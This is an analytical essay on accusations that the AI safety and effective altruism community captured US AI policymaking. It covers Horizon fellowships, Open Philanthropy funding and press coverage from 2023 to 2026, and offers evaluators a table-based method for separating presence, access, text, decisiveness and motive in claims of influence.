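# Claims That the AI Safety Community Captured AI Policy, and How Evaluators Can Use Them as Evidence

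## What is claimed about the AI safety community's influence on AI law

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have been proposing laws on advanced artificial intelligence since 2023, and people disagree about who shaped those proposals. Much of the dispute is about the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Journalists, company executives and politicians have accused this community of taking over AI policymaking. People in the community have also claimed influence. These accounts are most of the available evidence about where an AI law came from, and most of the people who give them benefit from being believed.

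### Who the claims are about

The AI safety community is loose and has no membership list. Much of its early money came from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar or hour. An AFP explainer carried by The Standard in October 2026 traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell to measure how much good charities do, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income. The movement's large causes came to include global poverty, farm animals and catastrophic risks to humanity, including those from AI. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, add that many adherents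 went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products worried them.

EA and the AI safety community overlap but are not the same. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of EA, though Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and former roommate. An evaluator has to define "the community" before crediting it with anything, because an accuser can include Anthropic and an insider can leave it out.

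The claims mention Coefficient Giving more often than any other funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation and became independent in June 2017. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so that name applies to earlier events. The funder has always been open about wanting to affect policy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, as an example of how much good governing a technology can do.

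Most of the accusations about staff in government concern the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists (Horizon fellows) while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. According to Horizon's own notice, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), placements last up to two years and the program has more than 100 fellows and alumni. Open Philanthropy incubated the program and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, according to an interviewer in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Such placements predate the dispute. TechCongress, a separate nonprofit now in its eleventh year, has placed 140 technologists in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and its founder copied the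 model from a health foundation's fellowship for medical professionals.

### What an evaluator is trying to estimate

An evaluator of policy advocacy is anyone who has to judge whether advocacy changed a policy and by how much, including people who work for funders, universities or newsrooms. Evaluators work from influence claims, which are statements that an actor shaped a policy, whether meant as accusations or boasts. Such a claim involves both attribution, the judgement of how much of an outcome is due to a given actor, and counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that actor.

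The influence a group claims over a law can differ greatly from the influence it had. In an invented example, a senator is writing a bill with a clause requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. An AI safety nonprofit, a consumer group and an insurers' association each ask her for the clause. She already favoured the idea and had put a similar clause in a bill two years before. The clause becomes law, and all three groups tell their donors that they won it.

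Suppose the clause had a 95 per cent chance if all three groups asked for it, 90 per cent if only two did, and 60 per cent if none did. The counterfactual impact of the nonprofit, like that of each other group, is then 5 points. Together, the three groups added 35 points. Attribution has to divide those points among them, and an equal split gives each group nearly 12, more than double its counterfactual impact. A funder deciding whether to renew the nonprofit's grant probably wants the first figure, while a historian explaining the law may prefer the second. Both figures are far below the full credit that each group claimed, and the senator's own opinion contributed more than all three groups combined.

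Evaluators of real organisations seldom estimate whether those organisations changed any law. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors, interviewed Horizon fellows and people in the policy world for its report *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It reported that Horizon had placed every fellow and that everyone who finished had stayed in policy or public service. These facts are useful for judging placement and careers, but they don't show whether any law came out differently, and fellows have an obvious reason to speak well of the program that paid them.

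### Why the public record is thin

Nobody can look up the probabilities in a real case, and the public record gives little to estimate them from because drafting happens in private. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, ethanelasky (2026) reported that people involved in writing a bill had pitched him draft language on government-licensed evaluators of AI systems. Some versions might shut out well-known testing nonprofits. Readers have only his account of that language.

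Congressional staff rarely speak on the record either. In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reports asking Senate offices what their Horizon fellows did. A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal would not say whether his fellow was helping with a plan to license AI developers, and Senator Mike Rounds's office did not answer. Bordelon also quotes an email in which a researcher at RAND, a large think tank, attached a licensing proposal that he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staffers. The researcher asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet" (RAND's spokesperson said the document was not yet final). Such a request may be ordinary, but it means that an outsider who later compares a bill with its sources will probably not find the proposal.

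Funding is better documented, though the record has gaps. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, once published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director writes that this "radical transparency didn't scale well", and that each fund now shows its own featured grants in place of one central database. Election money is harder to trace. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, passed at least $5.5 million from donors it does not name to super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on campaign advertising), according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Industry-friendly nonprofits such as Build American AI also keep their donors private.

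Even when a donation is disclosed, people can misjudge what it will pay for. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred that use, and that neither organization had said so until Transformer asked. For some weeks, politicians and journalists thought the safety side had more money for elections than it did.

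The rest is largely press investigations, political attacks, fundraising reports and denials. Nearly all of it comes from people who benefit if the audience believes their claims, whether or not the claims are true.

### The claims from October 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: Bordelon reported that a network built on Open Philanthropy's money was steering Washington towards the long-term risks of AI, and four days later Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".
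- 2024: Reporters gave the advantage to a loose industry campaign under IBM and Meta in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.
- 2025: The charge about placed fellows returned in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.
- October 2025: David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and blamed it for the wave of state AI bills.
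- July 2026: The commentator Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, described the AI safety presence in Washington as "only a handful of advocacy organisations".
- September 2026: The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported, while the White House attacked the movement in a memo.
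- September 2026: The newsletter writer sayerji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, credited a ban on superintelligence to ControlAI, a British campaign group, and on 9 November cut "drafted" back to "consulted on".
- Autumn 2026: The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, wrote that a book on extinction risk had won over Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of that ban, and that lawmakers were now seeking out its authors' side.
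- 29 October 2026: Student journalists alleged a premeditated campaign behind the calls for an AI slowdown in the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.
- 9 November 2026: Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an EA conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".
- November 2026: The midterm elections were a success for advocates of AI regulation according to Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, whose writers also called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.
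- 18 November 2026: ethanelasky complained that he and many people he talks to in the San Francisco Bay Area treat Washington as beyond their control.

Some insiders, such as Leicht and ethanelasky, describe the safety community's influence as weak. That description helps their appeals, since Leicht was urging donors to build a wider field and ethanelasky was urging colleagues to engage with bills. The safety community is also one of several parties trying to influence AI law. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, received $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and is spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A law can be weaker than the safety community wanted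 and still be stronger than it would have been without them.

### Levels of influence, and the separate charge of capture

The word "influence" covers statements of very different strength. They sort into four rising levels:

- Presence: the actor was there, as when a Horizon fellow has a desk in a Senate office.
- Access: somebody with a say in the decision heard the actor, as when a member of Congress takes a meeting.
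- Text: the actor's words or ideas went into the policy, as when a campaign group writes a bill that a legislator then introduces.
- Decisiveness: the outcome would have differed without the actor, which is what Brandes claimed for the pioneers of AI safety.

Evidence for one level is only weak evidence for the next. All three groups in the invented case could truthfully claim influence on the text, but each made only a 5-point difference to the outcome. A group can also influence the text without access, since a legislator can copy a clause from a model bill it published. The levels are most useful for catching a claim that moves to a higher level than its evidence supports. When sayerji replaced "drafted" with "consulted on", the claim about the American bill dropped from the text level to something nearer access, because "consulted on" fits anything from one phone call to a page of edits.

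All four levels concern cause and effect, whereas regulatory capture concerns whose interests the rules serve. Capture means that rules serve a narrow lobby, or a group they should restrain, instead of the public. A road-safety charity that gets a seat-belt law through parliament has had decisive influence, but hardly anyone would say that it captured transport policy. A rule can also favour a large company that never asked for it. Showing capture therefore takes evidence about what a rule does and who benefits, as well as who pushed for it. In 2023 critics told Bordelon that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that such rules would burden exactly those well-resourced firms. The effect of licensing on those firms can be assessed without knowing whether a fellow drafted any of the rules.

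A charge of corrupt motive is a separate claim that the actor sought private gain or hid its real purpose. Whether a law is good or enriches an incumbent does not establish whether its supporters were sincere. Mowshowitz rejects the capture charge, arguing that companies trying to spread fear for profit would not discourage their own employees from talking about the danger. That is some evidence about the companies' motives, though executives may want certain rules and still dislike staff speaking out of turn. It is not evidence of how much influence the nonprofits had.

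Taking these claims at face value could mislead an evaluator. According to them, the AI safety community took over Washington in October 2023, lost its advantage the next year, amounted to a handful of organisations in July 2026, and was orchestrating a national campaign by that October. Some of this could be true, since influence rises and falls. But the speakers were counting different things (salaries, lobbyists, organisations and personal ties), and none of those counts establishes that any law turned out differently as a result.

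Dismissing the claims because the speakers have something to gain is just as bad an error. The sayerji newsletter is openly hostile to ControlAI, but its corrected version still contains the useful fact that a British campaign group gave input on an American bill and the sponsors' press materials did not mention it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman disputed most of what Bordelon's critics alleged, but not that his organisation had paid for the fellowship's first cohort. Founders Pledge writes for donors, but others could check its count of fellows who stayed in public service. Drafters and staff have said so little on the record that an evaluator who refuses all such sources has almost nothing left to work with, and will be tempted to treat the lack of evidence as a finding that the community had no influence.

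## Breaking an accusation into parts that can be checked

A newspaper story about influence usually mixes strongly and weakly supported claims, and a reader who accepts the strongest can easily accept the rest. To avoid this, an evaluator can make a table and rewrite each claim of influence as one sentence that names an actor and a specific act. Next to each sentence, the evaluator can record the claim's level, the evidence the author offered, the accused's reply, and the record that would settle the question. Claims about motive go in separate rows because none of the four levels covers them.

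Bordelon's Politico article of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, is a good one to practise on. He did a lot of reporting and printed the replies, but the headline goes well beyond what he found.

| Claim | Level | Evidence offered | Reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money pays more than a dozen fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Presence | Horizon's website; a grant of nearly $3 million | No denial | Already settled |
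| Fellows take part in closed discussions of AI law | Access | Photographs of two fellows inside a Senate forum | One office: our fellow works under senior staff | Attendance lists, briefing memos, colleagues' recollections |
| Fellows write AI bills | Text | A funder's page that mentions "drafting legislation"; an office that would not comment | Two offices: the senator decides | Dated drafts, with the names of the people who edited them |
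| The network "took over Washington" | Decisiveness | None | Horizon: we pursue no policy goals | What lawmakers wanted beforehand and what they passed |
| Attention to long-term risk will crowd out present harms | Decisiveness | Critics' fears | RAND: analysts can discuss both | Hearings and bills on each subject, before and after |
| The fellowship picks people who believe in long-term AI risk | Motive | A 2022 document | Horizon and Open Philanthropy: we do not screen for beliefs | Applications and scoring notes from the first rounds |
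| The network serves OpenAI and Anthropic | Motive | Investments, a grant, board seats, a marriage | Open Philanthropy: "misguided" | Positions the network took on rules that would cost those firms money |

### Presence and access

The first row is supported, since Horizon itself published its fellows' names and hosts. But the total covers several kinds of job. The first class, which Open Philanthropy announced in 2022, had 15 people, of whom two went to Congress, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity.

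By October 2023 Bordelon had named six congressional hosts: the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Young's spokesperson said the fellow there worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking and has some provisions on AI research. That leaves four offices where a fellow's main subject was AI. Four is far fewer than a reader would expect from the headline, but it is still a lot for a programme in its second year, especially as two of the offices belonged to senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had put in charge of AI legislation.

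As evidence of access, Bordelon relied on photographs from the AI Insight Forum of September 2023, a meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers that was closed to the press. The photographs show that two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, attended, but not that anybody listened to them. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who told Bordelon that the network was steering lawmakers towards the wrong risks, attended the same forum, so attendance is as much evidence of access for a leading critic of the network as it is for its fellows.

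One of the denials is better evidence of access. While playing down the fellow's role, Heinrich's spokesperson said the office "benefits from the input of fellows with a wide range of experiences". The spokesperson thereby conceded that people in the office hear what the fellow thinks. The article also describes a public hearing where Jeff Alstott of RAND testified about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney clearly heard him, but "underscored" suggests he was already frightened.

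### Text

Bordelon wrote that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His main evidence was the web page on which Open Philanthropy invited applications in 2021, before it had chosen any fellows. The page lists what fellows in congressional offices could expect to do, including research, educating members, drafting legislation, preparing for hearings and building coalitions. Bordelon quoted this job advertisement accurately. It makes it likely that some fellow helped draft legislation, as congressional staff generally do, but it doesn't show which bill a fellow worked on or which words in it the fellow wrote.

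The other evidence was that Blumenthal's office refused to describe its fellow's work. The office might have refused because the fellow had written the licensing plan or because it never discusses its staff, so the refusal should change an evaluator's view very little.

Even a leaked draft in the fellow's handwriting would not show where its ideas came from. The fellow had come to Blumenthal straight from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. Any licensing clause the fellow handled could have started with Open Philanthropy's circle, with OpenAI, or with a senator who had heard Altman make the case. Because all of them shared the idea of licensing, only an unusual detail, such as an odd threshold or a distinctive definition that appears in one group's proposal and nowhere else, could point to a particular source.

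### What became of the licensing plan

The article raised concerns about a bill that did not yet exist. In October 2023, licensing was one item in a legislative framework, an outline from Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley of what a law might contain. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that in late December Schumer, one of the hosts of the forums, still described comprehensive AI legislation as something Congress had yet to draft.

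The following year Politico reported that lobbyists opposed to strict rules for the most advanced models were winning, and gave Representative Ted Lieu as an example. In 2023 Lieu had said that such systems left him "freaked out" and had called for regulation. By the time of the report he co-chaired the House task force on AI and said he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. Congress does not appear to have required a licence to develop advanced AI since then.

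The network could not have decided the outcome of the policy that most alarmed the article's critics, because there was no outcome. If the network had taken over Washington in 2023, it's hard to see why it couldn't keep a sympathetic congressman's support for a year.

The network may still have helped get licensing onto the senators' list, and a failed proposal can change what lawmakers consider next. To test whether the network helped, an evaluator would need to know who first suggested licensing to Blumenthal and Hawley, and when. The article's only lead is that in April 2023, months before the framework, Alstott claimed to have shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. Bordelon doesn't report whether any of them worked for Blumenthal or Hawley, or whether the two senators already had the idea.

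The claim about crowding out is also unproven. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Congress might get only "one shot" at AI. Testing this forecast would have required a count of hearings and bills. The first fellowship class also doesn't fit the claim well. One fellow went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Another had organised for Data for Black Lives, which helped hold a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023 to draw attention back to the harms of existing AI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, also wrote in the Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows worked on auditing AI tools for equity.

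### Money and motive

Most of the financial ties that Bordelon listed are matters of record:

- In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz then led.
- In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI.
- In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic.
- By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held one of Anthropic's four board seats, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.
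- Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. If he keeps that pledge he gains nothing personally, but his philanthropy still has more to spend when Anthropic does well. A conflict of interest exists whenever someone's position gives them a reason to favour one outcome, whatever they go on to do, so these ties are enough to establish one. They don't show what Open Philanthropy was trying to achieve.

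The article also left out a closer tie than most of those it listed. In a 2021 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AMA The New Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers named Muehlhauser as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the fellowship. The fellowship put staff into Congress, and two years after the session Muehlhauser was on the board of a company that Congress was considering regulating.

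Disagreement over licensing complicates the claim about motive. Altman, who heads OpenAI, supported licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Bordelon reported Clark's opposition in a single sentence of a long article. If the network's purpose was to enrich both companies through licences, Clark was publicly arguing against his own financial interest. One tweet is weak evidence about a company's lobbying, and people sometimes publicly oppose policies that would benefit them. Still, the two firms need separate rows in the table from here on, because Altman and Clark took opposite positions on the policy that supposedly served both companies.

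#### Did the fellowship select for belief?

Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement", even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Bordelon contrasted these denials with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The document described the programme as open to people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also stated that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

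Older documents make the denials look less comfortable:

- The 2021 announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, gave the aim as growing the community of people who worked where US policy met Open Philanthropy's work "motivated" by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.
- In the question-and-answer session, the organisers said they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity. They gave this as a difference from older fellowships.
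- Applicants had to write a short statement on how their plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals, according to the prompts in *Technology Policy Fellowship*.
- On the application page, Open Philanthropy wrote that outside advisers "will help us review and evaluate applications".

The organisers wrote all of this to recruit people, before anyone had accused them of anything, so they had no reason to hide a preference. It shows that they had one in 2021. Whether it contradicts the denials depends on how closely one reads them. People can be interested in the long-term effects of AI without believing that it may kill everyone, and Zwetsloot was describing Horizon in 2023, after it had left Open Philanthropy. Levine's denial is harder to reconcile with the page because he was talking about the earlier period. He might still be right if "us" meant the consultants who ran the programme under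 Open Philanthropy's name, and Zwetsloot did tell the Chronicle that he had run it independently.

The people chosen are another kind of evidence. Three of the 15 biographies in the first class list earlier posts at institutes concerned with existential or long-term risk, while several others describe work on fairness, privacy or consumer protection. The programme seems to have favoured people with a background in existential or long-term risk rather than required one. Nobody outside the programme knows who was turned down, so an evaluator can't say how strong the preference was.

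Zwetsloot also did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings have since provided a partial answer. Grantable, a database built from them, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors not named in the filings. If all of that also came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would be about 86 per cent. Their true share is probably somewhere between the two figures, which is consistent with both Zwetsloot's remark that Open Philanthropy was to be one funder among several and the critics' view that it was the one that mattered.

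### Fellows whom technology companies paid for

Seven weeks after the first article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a very similar arrangement with different donors. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a science nonprofit that has placed fellows in government for 50 years, had added six AI specialists to its usual class and put them in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows had started work by October.

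The replies resembled Horizon's. The companies and AAAS said the companies had no part in choosing fellows, and a Senate aide said the senator set the direction of the office's work. Heinrich and Rounds each had one of the new fellows as well as a Horizon fellow.

Bordelon treated the two programmes alike on conflict of interest, but not on influence. In both articles he quoted Tim Stretton, an ethics specialist at the Project On Government Oversight, who objected that funders with a stake in legislation should not pay the people who work on it. In December Bordelon wrote that the six fellows were "helping shape how key players in Congress approach the debate", which infers influence from their presence, but nobody at Politico wrote that Microsoft had taken over Washington.

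Some of that difference is fair. Open Philanthropy paid for the whole of the first Horizon class, while the five companies paid for about a third of the AAAS one. Open Philanthropy also gave tens of millions of dollars to think tanks whose researchers testified to Congress and recommended licensing, so the October article was about more than a fellowship. But the companies had a direct commercial interest in the laws under discussion and had their own lobbyists. The fellowships alone are not evidence of a takeover in either case. If hosting a fellow gave the funder control of an office, two rival funders would have controlled Heinrich's office at once.

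The fellows are also hard to sort into a safety camp and an industry camp. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the industry-backed programme, from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon now says it takes no corporate money itself, but its money and corporate money paid for the same six people.

### The Washington Examiner's version

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner repeated the charge and linked it to a specific bill. It counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had hosted Horizon fellows. One was the office of Senator Jim Banks, who had introduced the GAIN AI Act in August. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour keeping such chips from China. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether its fellow had shaped the bill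 and got no answer.

This accusation is better than Politico's in one respect, because it concerns a named bill, which can be compared with earlier drafts and proposals. The reporters also found two profiles in which Horizon credited its fellows with work on export controls. According to one, a fellow spent the placement at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". Horizon chose those words to advertise the programme, and they fit poorly with its statement to the newspaper that it does not advance policy positions, though a fellow can support a committee's policy without Horizon having one. But neither fellow worked for Banks, so the evidence about the GAIN AI Act is again only that a fellow was placed in the office and that a question went unanswered.

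The newspaper also mentioned an obvious rival explanation, which is that national security hawks want export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Banks's office had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The letters were written while the fellow worked for Banks, so they can't show what he would have done without a fellow, but his record from before the fellow arrived could.

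Horizon's placement process complicates every accusation of this kind. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and host organisations talk and pair up when both see a fit. A senator who already worries about Chinese access to chips is more likely to want a fellow who knows about chips, so offices with fellows would produce more bills of this sort even if no fellow influenced one. A fair test would compare Banks with similarly hawkish senators who had no fellow. It would also run the same search on offices with AAAS fellows, to see whether they introduced bills that Nvidia or Microsoft liked. Neither newspaper reported making these comparisons.

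It is also unclear whether those desks would have been empty without Horizon. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2021 notice that, among older programmes, TechCongress had received seven placement offers per fellow in 2020, and 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. Because demand for fellows exceeded supply, Horizon probably did increase the number of specialists in Congress. But a senator prominent in AI legislation could probably have found one elsewhere, as Heinrich and Rounds did.

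### A table to reuse

In the version below, the last column lists the kinds of record that are usually relevant to each row. An accusation may need several rows for a given level, or none.

| Level | Claim in one sentence | Evidence offered | Reply | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | | | | Staff lists, grant records, host offices' confirmation |
| Access | | | | Calendars, attendance lists, hearing transcripts |
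| Text | | | | Dated drafts, and earlier proposals with the same unusual wording |
| Decisiveness | | | | Lawmakers' earlier positions, rival causes, similar offices without the actor, what passed |
| Benefit | | | | Who pays and who gains under the rule |
| Motive | | | | What the actor supported when it was costly; documents from before the accusation |

A few faults come up repeatedly when people fill it in:

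- **Letting proof of presence stand in for proof of decisiveness.** It helps to hide the presence rows and see what is left to support the headline. For the October 2023 article, what is left is some evidence of access and none that any law changed.
- **Accepting a reply to a different claim.** Blumenthal's spokesperson said that he makes "his own, independent decisions on policy". That answers the question of who decides, and Bordelon had asked who was helping to write.
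- **Counting one source twice.** The Examiner's quotation from Stretton in 2025 repeats, word for word, what he had told Politico in 2023. Two articles then contain one expert's opinion, and he gave it two years before Banks introduced his bill.
- **Throwing out the whole story when one row fails.** A defender who points out that nobody proved a takeover has not answered Stretton. His objection is to who pays congressional staff, and it would stand even if no fellow had ever changed a word of a bill.

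## Why journalists, companies and politicians make these claims

Reporters, AI investors and presidential advisers may all say that the AI safety community has too much power, but each gains something different if people believe it. An evaluator who knows what the speaker gains can tell which way the claim probably errs, but can't tell from that alone whether it is false. The evaluator can also more easily pick out the parts that the speaker had no reason to distort or could not have distorted without getting caught.

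### How much a biased speaker can tell a listener

"Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a version of this problem. The speaker knows the truth, wants the listener to believe something slightly different, and can say anything without penalty. The listener can't check the statement but knows which way the speaker leans.

Suppose a lobbyist knows how much influence the safety community had over a bill, on a scale from 0 to 100. To a committee chair, every value seems equally likely. The lobbyist wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 10. Knowing that, she would subtract 10, so he would add 20, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

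Crawford and Sobel showed that vague statements can still be credible. With a 10-point gap, the lobbyist can credibly make two: "a little" when the truth is below 30, and "a lot" when it is above. The chair then guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. The lobbyist has no reason to lie. If the truth is 20, he wants her to believe 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. With a 5-point gap, he can make three distinct credible statements. Once the gap reaches 25 points, she learns nothing from what he says.

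At best, a phrase like "took over Washington" is as vague as the lobbyist's "a lot", and from a speaker with a large stake it may carry no information about the amount of influence. But the model covers only claims that can't be checked and have no consequences for the speaker. A newspaper that prints a false grant figure may have to correct it or defend a lawsuit, so the names and sums in an accusation can be right even when its description of the influence is uninformative.

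To correct for a speaker's bias, a listener also has to know what it is. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes an anonymous Democratic donor who called the beliefs of effective altruists crazy and dangerous. It discloses that the donor has invested in an AI company but doesn't name the company. An investor in Anthropic and an investor in one of its rivals would probably be biased in different directions, so a reader can't correct for the donor's bias.

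Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second speaker in "A Model of Expertise" (2001). In their model, the listener gains nothing from a second expert who leans the same way as the first, but always gains from one who leans the other way. When many Trump officials have already attacked EA, another attack from one of them therefore adds very little evidence. A statement from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who sympathises with the safety community, adds more. In October 2025 he wrote that AI safety had lobbied and "has been influential, particularly on the previous administration", in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #138 Part 2*.

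### Reporters and the people who talk to them

Stories about hidden influence attract readers, and a billionaire who pays congressional staff makes a better story than a senator who has held the same opinion for years. Reporters are therefore likely to overstate funders' influence, especially in headlines. Even a careful investigation will tend to give funders too much credit, because reporters can find records of grants and staff but not of a lawmaker's private worries.

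The facts behind these claims are usually sound. A week after Bordelon's article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded think tanks had opened in recent months, that most had links to EA, and that their goal was to influence how lawmakers regulate AI. Anyone can check those statements about presence, money and aims, but the word "influencing" in the headline implies some success, which is harder to check.

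Reporters also depend on whoever chooses to contact them. People who think a fellowship is harmless have no reason to call Politico about it, so a reporter hears mostly from rivals and critics. Leakers have motives too, and whoever gave Curi and Caputo the memo attacking EA might have wanted to spread the attack or to embarrass its author.

The vaguest words in a story need the most interpretation. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that "allies" of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. An ally could be a donor, a relative or somebody who agrees with the company, and each meaning would need different evidence.

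Some reporters have a financial tie of their own. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Open Philanthropy has funded, pays for fellows in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, the newsletter that corrected the record on Anthropic's $20 million. That funding gives Transformer a reason to treat the safety side leniently, though it did not do so in that case.

### Researchers who study present harms

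Researchers who work on biased algorithms, surveillance or workers' rights compete with the safety community for hearing slots, grants and the attention of a few congressional staff. They gain if lawmakers see long-term risk as a distraction funded by rich people, so they have a reason to overstate how much the safety community controls the agenda and to treat time spent on extinction risk as time taken from work on discrimination.

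They are also well placed to notice a change, because they were in the same meetings as the safety community, competing for policymakers' time. Venkatasubramanian had worked on AI policy in the White House before he warned Bordelon that Congress might get only one chance. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the other side, acknowledged the "ethics" researchers' complaints about the safety community's influence and did not dismiss them.

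Their prediction about crowding out has had one good test, though only in public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). People who read headlines about catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. The result weakens the researchers' claim about Congress only a little, because survey respondents can worry about more things, while a Senate committee has a fixed number of hearing days.

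### Companies and investors who oppose regulation

AI companies save money when a rule fails, and they gain if voters think the rule came from a small, secretive lobby. The super PAC Leading the Future has used this argument. Its spokesman told Wired that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation (*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, 2026). The super PAC itself reported $140 million in contributions and commitments, with $51 million available to spend as of April. Such a group has another reason to exaggerate, because a powerful enemy helps it raise money.

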